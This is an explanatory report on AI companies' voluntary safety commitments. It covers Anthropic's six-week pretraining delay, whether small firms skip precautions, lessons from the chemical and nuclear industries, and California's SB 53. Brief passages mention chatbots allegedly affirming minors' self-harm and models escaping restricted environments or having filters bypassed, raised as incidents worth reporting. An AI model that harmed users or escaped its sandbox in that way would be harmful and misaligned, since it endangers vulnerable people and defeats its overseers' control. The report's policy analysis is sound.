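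| 14-day wait, if kept throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

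A six-week delay achieves much less than a two-week wait, mainly because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is on hold. If Larkfield, the invented company, postpones a training run from 1 November to mid-December, its researchers spend those six weeks finding better training methods and improving the models they already have. The run then uses the better methods, so the new model arrives late but is more capable than the one Larkfield would have trained in November. Larkfield loses only the progress it would have made by having the new model earlier. Lifland estimates that a 42-day postponement delays dangerous capabilities by 5% to 7% of that time, but thinks this is slightly too low.

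Once AI does much of the research, each new model speeds up work on the next. The waiting period keeps researchers on the older model for another 14 days with each generation. The total delay is less than 14 days multiplied by the number of generations, because the older model remains useful. White-collar automation is probably delayed more, because it comes after more models have gone through the waiting period.

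The estimate of 2 to 3 days concerns one delay that Anthropic says it has already begun. The estimates of 2 and 4 weeks assume that the wait stays in place throughout the fastest period of progress, when the temptation to drop it would be greatest, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. If only Anthropic waited, it would do little to stop a rival from reaching the same milestones. All of these estimates depend on a speculative model of how AI improves itself, and Lifland says the uncertainty around the longer wait is high.

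The six weeks could also improve safety in ways that days of delay don't measure. If 100 extra people use that time to make the weights much harder to steal, the risk could fall substantially even though the next model's abilities arrive almost on schedule. That benefit depends on what Anthropic gets done by January, which the forecast doesn't estimate.

### Was six weeks a real sacrifice?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the race is so close. He says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice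 as fast as a year earlier. If so, the company now makes about as much progress on those tasks in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks then.

This argument depends on six calendar weeks meaning six weeks of lost progress, which Lifland's estimate contradicts. If research continues and later training runs benefit from it, Anthropic has given up much less than half of its lead. It will probably release its next product later than planned and could lose customers as a result, but its technical knowledge as a whole won't be six weeks behind.

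Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much slowing down the world needs. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Six weeks is useful for finishing a security project, but trivial if nobody will know how to control superhuman AI for another decade.

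A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a deception, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker against the milder possibility that a November start was always optimistic and the safety work filled a gap that would have opened anyway. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing its earlier schedule or showing it to an outsider.

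Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the six-week delay. The company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, after raising a record $81 billion, and one day's trading in such a new stock is weak evidence of how investors viewed any single piece of news. Still, the rise fits poorly with Karnofsky's prediction that a pause in early 2026 would have helped Anthropic's rivals raise money. He was discussing an open-ended pause, which would be much harder to withstand than a six-week delay by a company with tens of billions of dollars in new cash. Politicians and the public had also become more worried about AI by November.

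The timing also made the delay less of a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had already lost several weeks to its own pauses, and another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Chinese developers were falling further behind. Anthropic may have been willing to wait because it expected to lose little ground. That would be a sensible time to slow down, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

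Amodei says Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

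### Did rivals follow?

Amodei's case for acting first depends on other companies copying what Anthropic does. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, restraint helps Anthropic attract staff, which offsets some of what it loses. That makes restraint less of a sacrifice but also more likely to last. Mowshowitz likes the idea but cautions that people who want a job at Anthropic know it cares about safety, so they may name a safety practice to fit in, and its rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

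Nobody had clearly matched the November measures by early December. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down, but a few days was too soon to expect an answer. OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They were proposing rules for the whole industry, which is easier than delaying their own model.

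OpenAI had shown some interest in slowing down before Anthropic's announcement. Siddiqui reports that in September Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, although agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI's pauses also came before Anthropic's delay, so they can't be a response to it. If either company influenced the other, OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic, because OpenAI's accidents gave the whole industry a reason to be careful and made it easier for its closest competitor to wait.

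## Do smaller and trailing firms bypass safety commitments?

Anthropic could afford to delay training its next model for six weeks partly because it had tens of billions of dollars in new cash. A startup with only enough money for another year might not survive such a delay, and a company trying to catch up would be tempted to keep working while the leader waited. If these companies skip precautions that the leaders take, they could win customers with riskier products and give the leaders a reason to relax their own rules.

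Being small, being behind and releasing open-weight models are different things, though people who raise this worry often conflate them. xAI trails the leaders but can draw on Elon Musk's fortune. Alibaba Cloud releases open-weight models but belongs to one of China's largest companies. OpenAI was fairly small in November 2022, when it released ChatGPT ahead of much larger rivals.

Being small, trailing competitors and publishing model weights could each weaken safety. A small company has less money for precautions and less to lose in court. A trailing company may gain more from moving quickly. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up control over how people use the model.

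### Why a small company might take fewer precautions

Many precautions cost about the same whatever a company's size. A developer with a thousand customers needs much the same test for dangerous biological knowledge as one with a hundred million, but it has far fewer sales to pay for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that competition can make this worse, because each firm then sells less and earns less from any safety research it pays for. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products.)

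Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't afford to compensate the people it harms. Suppose Pinmoor, an invented startup, has $50 million and a model with a 1% chance of doing $2 billion of damage to strangers. A $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. A giant company with the same model would have to pay for all the damage, so the safeguard would save it 0.5% × $2 billion, or $10 million on average, and would be worth buying. Pinmoor can't lose more than its $50 million, so the safeguard would save it only 0.5% × $50 million, or $250,000 on average, which gives it a financial reason to skip the safeguard.

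This calculation leaves out Pinmoor's future. If the owners think the company will be worth $1.2 billion, a ruinous lawsuit would cost them all of that, so the safeguard is worth 0.5% × $1.2 billion, or $6 million, and they should buy it for $5 million. But a startup may be more likely to fail from running out of money than from a lawsuit. If spending the $5 million makes Pinmoor just one percentage point more likely to fail before its next funding round, that risk costs the owners another $12 million on average, and the safeguard is a bad deal again.

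Trout takes this point from a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In it, companies that mainly fear poor profits take even less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict, but those that mainly fear lawsuits can take more care than a rich company would. Studies of other industries have found that firms in financial trouble tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work, although tight budgets could cause this in several ways.

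Trout considered which AI developers would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, if they faced a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, and Anthropic's finances have improved a great deal since then.

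Trout expected the judgment-proof problem to be the industry's main one but decided it wasn't. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because they care more about winning the race for the market. That is a guess about two unusual people, but it fits the situation of many AI startups, for which losing the race is a more immediate danger than a rare catastrophe because investors may leave a startup that falls behind.

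### What surveys of AI startups have found

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. Of the 3,790 companies they contacted, 225 (6%) replied. Their main tables cover 160 firms, which had 36 employees on average. The principles they asked about mostly concerned privacy and bias, not catastrophic risks.

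Of these firms, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Their principles had led 23% of all the firms to turn down business, 21% to stop using some training data and 7% to dismiss an employee. The researchers asked about these actions only at the 93 firms that had principles. Among those, about 40% had turned down business and 35% had stopped using some training data.

These figures are high for young companies with little money to spare, but the true figures for startups in general are probably lower. Companies that care about ethics may have been more likely to respond, and Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that a firm might attribute refusing a sale to its principles when it would have refused anyway.

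About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had AI principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. (Both figures are above the overall 58%, so they must come from a slightly different set of firms.) Once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, having fewer than 11 employees made no statistically significant difference to whether a startup had principles.

A startup's relationships seemed to matter more than its size. Startups that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and about 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. The large companies may have pressed their partners to behave well or chosen partners that already did.

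Startups with experience of the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, were about 24 percentage points more likely to have AI principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. The training data result is partly circular, because deleting data to comply with the GDPR counted as one kind of experience with it.

More recent surveys suggest that small companies have fewer people and procedures for this work. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) collected 351 responses between February and May 2025:

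| Does the company have... | Up to 500 employees | 501 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy on using AI | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| A person or office in charge of AI governance | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| A plan for responding to AI incidents | 36% | 62% | 51% |

Small companies did worst on all three measures, but the largest companies did slightly worse than medium-sized ones. A company may need to reach a certain size before it can afford a specialist, beyond which further growth makes little difference. Pressure to launch quickly varied less with size, with 54% of respondents at small companies and 49% at large ones naming it as an obstacle to good governance. The survey had a commercial sponsor, and nearly a third of the respondents' organisations used AI but did not develop it. Its "small" companies could also be much larger than a typical startup.

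*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes the problem inside one startup. A single AI governance officer had been translating legal requirements into technical language and asking for colleagues' attention while they prepared launches. A workshop made the rest of the staff more aware of this work, but afterwards seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

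Deng and colleagues reviewed research on responsible AI and found several studies in which people at startups understood why they should check for bias or explain a model's decisions, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. Small firms therefore seem to lack time and money more than concern. None of these studies tested whether small firms' products were more dangerous, or whether small firms were more likely to break a public promise.

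### Google's chatbot and the people who left

Google's handling of its early chatbots shows both restraint and a way around it. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, built a chatbot called Meena, which the company presented in a 2020 research paper. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the team wanted to release it, at least to a limited group. A former product manager said Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the type of model that ChatGPT uses, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA.

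Google's principles probably constrained it here, but executives also worried that a public demonstration could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A startup with no reputation or search engine had much less to lose.

De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked them to stay. They founded Character.AI, whose customers chat with invented characters and imitations of famous people. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google's power to stop its own product didn't prevent them from building another one elsewhere.

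Google moved faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 6 February 2023 it announced a chatbot, Bard, which was based partly on LaMDA and which it planned to release widely within weeks. Google told reporters that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement about chatbots. The preview of Bard contained a factual error.

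In February 2023, Google was about as large as it had been a year earlier and still had its AI principles. The main difference was that a rival now had a popular product and Google did not. Google had also made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, which could justify part of its change in approach. But it announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared and mentioned the excitement in its own explanation, so competition almost certainly explains much of the timing.

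Company size explains less about startups' release decisions in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar technology and far less money than Google, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic held back an early version of Claude.

### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI later faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its founders had returned to Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

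Character.AI's bankruptcy looks like an example of the judgment-proof problem. Anyone with an unsettled claim against the company must now compete with its other creditors, and the people who designed the product left two years before the bankruptcy. But the bankruptcy doesn't show that Character.AI took fewer precautions because it expected to avoid paying claims. The company also had trouble earning enough revenue, which could have bankrupted a careful company too.

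Such allegations are not confined to startups. According to the Future of Life Institute, families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Nobody can know whether LaMDA would have caused fewer problems if Google had released it in 2021. Google's reviewers had general concerns about safety and fairness, and may not have foreseen the danger of a teenager becoming attached to an invented character.

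### DeepSeek, Mistral and the case for open models

Neither Mistral nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published a safety framework by June 2026, but only Mistral had promised one at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek avoided the commitment by not making it, as any company can when commitments are voluntary. The Future of Life Institute says DeepSeek's rating largely reflects the regulations it faces in China, so the lack of a framework doesn't mean the company operates without rules.

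Besides complaining about the AI Safety Index, Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is also a risk, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on that concentration of power. This is a serious argument for open-weight models, because any researcher with enough computing power can repeat the developer's tests on them, study their inner workings and publish the results.

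But outside scrutiny mostly begins after release. If researchers find that a released model can help a novice make a weapon, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. A procedure for deciding whether to release a model is therefore more important for Mistral than for a company that can switch its model off. Adopting a framework would not stop Mistral from publishing weights, since Meta published its own framework in February 2025 while releasing its Llama models with open weights.

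Open-weight releases also limit how much time a leader gains by holding back a model. If another developer had published the weights of an equally capable model six months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, software companies would have had only those six months to fix the flaws in their software. Attackers could then have removed any restrictions from the open model. A trailing company can therefore undo some of the benefit of the leader's caution without overtaking it, by reaching the same ability while others are still unprepared.

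### Small firms that inherit a larger firm's rules

Most small AI companies don't train frontier models, and many pay to use another company's. A startup that builds a tutoring app on a large developer's model has to accept that developer's terms of use. The model will refuse certain requests whatever the startup wants, and the developer can monitor the app's traffic and cut off access. Anthropic enforced its limits on surveillance and weapons even against the Pentagon, so a startup would have little chance of negotiating them away.

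Impink (2024), in *AI Startups and Ethics*, notes that a startup's biased AI could put the established firm it works with at risk. This could explain why startups that shared data with a large company were more likely to turn down business on principle. But sharing data isn't the same as renting a model, and the survey dates from 2021, so this is only indirect evidence that inherited rules work.

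These rules also have gaps. A developer's filters may stop Pinmoor's app from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but they won't necessarily stop Pinmoor from designing the app to keep lonely children talking. The developer earns money from Pinmoor's traffic, which may make it slow to act. Character.AI's founders set out to build their own technology, so no supplier could restrain them. Pinmoor could also escape most of a supplier's control by downloading an open-weight model, because nobody would monitor its use.

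Customers and investors sometimes reward a careful startup. Deng and colleagues report that teams became more serious about explaining their models' decisions once customers asked them to. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics* summarises a study that found startups with an ethics policy alone did no better than others, but also found evidence that investors rewarded those that took more costly steps as well, such as rejecting poor training data or seeking expert advice.

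Some startups sell safety as a product. Trout lists several that offer insurance for AI, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's own employer. An insurer has to pay when a product fails, so it has a reason to check the product first. But these policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents, so they give a developer little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

### Does size or position matter more?

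The nine companies in the AI Safety Index provide a rough comparison. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Size doesn't separate the two groups well. Alibaba is a very large company, and Anthropic was still a young startup when it published the first such framework in 2023, more than a year before Meta.

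All four companies without a safety framework trail the leaders, so position in the race separates companies with and without frameworks better than size does. Meta and xAI also trail but have frameworks, although xAI broke its own limit within a week of publishing it. But the four companies without frameworks also release many open-weight models, and three of the four are Chinese. Nine companies are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

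Large developers also neglect practices that don't depend on money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked whether seven leading models had published results on nine public tests of safety, fairness and related qualities. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Google and Meta could easily have paid for all nine, and nearly all the developers published results on tests of what their models could do. Some of them run private safety tests, but outsiders can't compare those results.

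A company's size seems to matter most for routine work, such as whether it has anyone to check a product for bias or respond to an incident, while its competitive position seems to matter more for the decision to launch. Google's change of pace is the best evidence for the effect of position, because the comparison is within a single company. But it is only one case, and the laboratory evidence that people take more risks when they are behind is weak.

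A company with no prospect of catching up gains little by skipping a safety test, while a leader with a rival just behind it may feel strong pressure to skip one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause, and three of them are the leaders. Laws that exempt developers below a certain size could therefore miss a small company close to the front, which has a strong reason to hurry and few staff to check its work.

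## Did voluntary safety programmes hold in other industries?

American chemical companies have run a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care since 1989. US law makes their larger plants report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years, which nobody has done for AI companies. The nuclear power industry started a much stricter programme a decade earlier, and many people think it worked.

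### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It hurt the whole chemical industry, because most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded by requiring all its members to adopt Responsible Care.

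Members accepted ten principles and six codes on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could use less paper in its offices and meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed itself once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote.

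### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, polluted more than similar firms when it began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

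When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between firms and between plants, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore weak evidence that membership did harm, though it gives no sign that membership helped.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found a worse result with more data, covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset between three and four years of that decline.

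To find equivalent plants, the researchers had to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the kind of firm that joins. One of their methods uses pressure on a company's other plants. If local politics forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company may find it cheaper to join, which also makes its Louisiana plant a member's plant. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits, so any difference there should come from membership. But if the company moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, this method would make membership look worse than it was.

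The size of the effect is less certain than the single figure suggests. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covering 2,735 plants, found no reduction in pollution for a given plant size, and an increase of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

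The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a cut of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

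The programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbours breathe most of the pollution. The company already wants to prevent explosions, so it has good reason to use what it learns from other members. If that is the reason, an AI programme should work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model, than against harm to other people.

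### Why a careless company might join

A voluntary programme can attract the worst performers, which economists call adverse selection. A dirty chemical company had more to gain from the Responsible Care badge than a clean one. Membership could help the dirty company fend off campaigners and, after an accident, argue in court that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all carry the same badge.

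Dirty firms could also have had an honest reason to join, since they had the most to learn from cleaner ones. King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting dirtier over time. But once a company has joined and the pressure on it eases, it may put less effort into cleaning up. Members' slower improvement fits that explanation.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without paying for it. Suppose ten equal companies could each spend $10 million on cleaner plants, and each clean-up would earn every company $2 million by improving the industry's reputation. The industry would gain $20 million from each clean-up, but the company paying for it would get back only $2 million, so it would rather let the others pay. A company large enough to receive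 60% of the benefit would gain $12 million and might pay even if nobody else did. King and Lenox make this argument about DuPont, and found that larger and better-known firms were more likely to join.

The Seoul commitments on AI could similarly hide poor safety practices. Anthropic, which has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, and Mistral, which has the worst, both signed, so a customer couldn't tell them apart by their signatures alone. This doesn't show that careless AI companies are more likely to sign, since DeepSeek, graded almost as low as Mistral, never did.

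### What outside certification changed

A defender of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to be certified by a third party. This looks like the obvious fix, and both Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had criticised the original programme for lacking such certification.

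Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Either study could have missed a small improvement.

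Certification can't do much if the standard is weak. An inspector who checks only that a company has a procedure for setting pollution targets will pass a company that sets easy targets. An outside audit of an AI safety framework could have the same weakness, because the developer chooses its own thresholds.

Andrew King, one of the researchers who first evaluated Responsible Care, still thinks outside checks matter. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes combine outside checks with a forum for revising the rules and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The certification studies suggest that checks alone are not enough. Responsible Care's results also can't be generalised to every voluntary programme, since Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found others quite effective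 at reducing pollution.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create a body to promote safety, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. It inspects plants, accredits training and shares lessons from equipment failures and mistakes. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that every US reactor gets a peer review about every two years, and that the institute is not allowed to lobby for the industry.

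The institute keeps its criticism private but makes it hard for chief executives to ignore. According to Claims Journal (2010), they must attend a meeting about the inspections, where those with poorly performing plants explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but knew less about its coal-fired units.

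A year after Three Mile Island, US reactors ran about 60% of the time; by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and that the country has had no nuclear accident since 1979. It also describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

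This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the chemical data because there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that a programme's effects are hard to identify when almost every firm joins at the same time. Government rules also applied to the same plants, and operators gained decades of experience. Much of the praise comes from executives and officials who helped run the system.

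### Conditions that helped the institute

Morris said the nuclear industry knew that "we sink or swim together", since one serious accident could turn the public against every reactor. Operators therefore had a strong reason to correct the worst among them, and peer inspection gave them a way to do it.

Insurance gave nuclear operators another reason to follow the institute's safety practices. Reddy, writing about how the nuclear model might apply to AI, explains that the US Price-Anderson Act makes operators buy as much private insurance as they can get. If damage from a major accident exceeds the responsible operator's cover, every operator may have to help pay for the excess. Insurers use the institute's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, so a poor safety record can cost a company money even without an accident.

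The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up the institute's programme with its power to shut plants down. The institute twice gave the regulator one of its assessments, and the regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry was small and that government regulation reduced competition, so a utility could afford to stop and make repairs.

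Safety also often paid for itself. An executive at the institute told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A well-informed owner might therefore have done some of what the institute advised anyway, but many owners were probably not well informed in 1979.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, spent years resisting a US requirement for companies to have full safety management systems, and favoured voluntary practices instead. The government announced the requirement only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and caused the worst offshore spill in US history. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

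Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record were less likely to follow through. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums this up as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Companies that volunteer without a threat may care more to begin with, so the finding doesn't mean that regulators should give up penalties. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

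Nuclear power may soon provide a test of this. The regulator plans to cut inspections, and its chair has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. Only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors has joined the institute's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others say they may join later, and many have yet to build anything. But if they stay out and the regulator cuts inspections, they will face fewer inspections than older operators did, without the institute's checks.

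### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear power is a popular model for AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from it, some about domestic safety regulation.

The small number of companies is a point in favour of the analogy with nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counts 26 utilities with reactors in the United States, and even fewer companies build frontier models. Such a small group can meet easily, and each member bears a large share of the damage if the industry loses public trust. But an American institute would have no leverage over Chinese developers, who compete in the same market.

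AI companies share a reputation only in part. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring demands to restrict them all. But after a smaller failure, customers can switch to a rival within minutes, so one company's scandal may increase another's sales. Airlines and aircraft makers have a stronger common interest because their own customers are in danger, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not be the developer's customers. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly. Major accidents then fell from 14 or 15 a year to about four or five by 1991, although the number of flights had grown at least tenfold.

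Peer inspection would be harder in AI because the companies are such close rivals. A utility loses little by showing another utility how it maintains a pump, but an OpenAI engineer who spent weeks inside Anthropic could learn valuable training methods. Oil & Gas Journal lists trade secrets and antitrust law among the obstacles to copying the nuclear institute in the oil industry, and both apply to AI. An institute with its own permanent inspectors could reduce the risk to trade secrets, but the inspectors would need enough access to notice when a company was hiding something.

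No insurance arrangement gives AI companies a comparable stake in one another's safety. If five developers had to split equally a $20 billion bill for an accident at any one of them, each would owe $4 billion and would have a strong reason to monitor the others. But the careless company would also pay only $4 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful unless the others did monitor it or it had to pay a larger share.

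A nuclear operator also needs a government licence to run a reactor, while AI developers have mostly been free to train and release models without one. New laws are beginning to add some outside pressure, but without it AI pledges look more like early Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute.

AI also changes faster than nuclear power. Reactors run for decades, so a lesson from one plant stays useful at others for years, and a review every two years is frequent enough. OpenAI announced its latest rewrite of its safety framework 16 months after the previous one, so an inspector who visited every two years could miss a whole version of the rules and several generations of models.

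Much of the harm that AI companies promise to prevent is hard to measure. Chemical plants report their emissions in pounds, but King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to be a useful measure, so operators can instead track unplanned shutdowns, which are much more common and show where a plant is weak. AI companies could similarly report events such as outsiders getting past a filter or a model breaking out of a restricted environment. But escapes are easier to miss than reactor shutdowns, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will record fewer of them and look safer than one that monitors them well.

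## Can laws and outside evaluators make commitments hold?

American nuclear operators listen to their industry's safety institute partly because a government regulator can shut their plants down. US regulators have no comparable power over AI developers. But since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. Outside evaluators have also started working inside Anthropic, where they can see unpublished records. These arrangements could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but they do much less about a company that writes lenient rules or loosens them before it would break them.

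### How California made a company's own promises enforceable

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them if they don't follow it. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The California Legislature's analysis of the bill puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

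The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. These companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
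- publish a report on each new frontier model
- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days
- send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of models
- let employees report dangers anonymously, without retaliation.

A developer has only 24 hours to tell the authorities about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). The duty to submit summaries about internal use applies even before a model's release, but the state keeps these summaries confidential, so the public can't compare them with the company's other statements.

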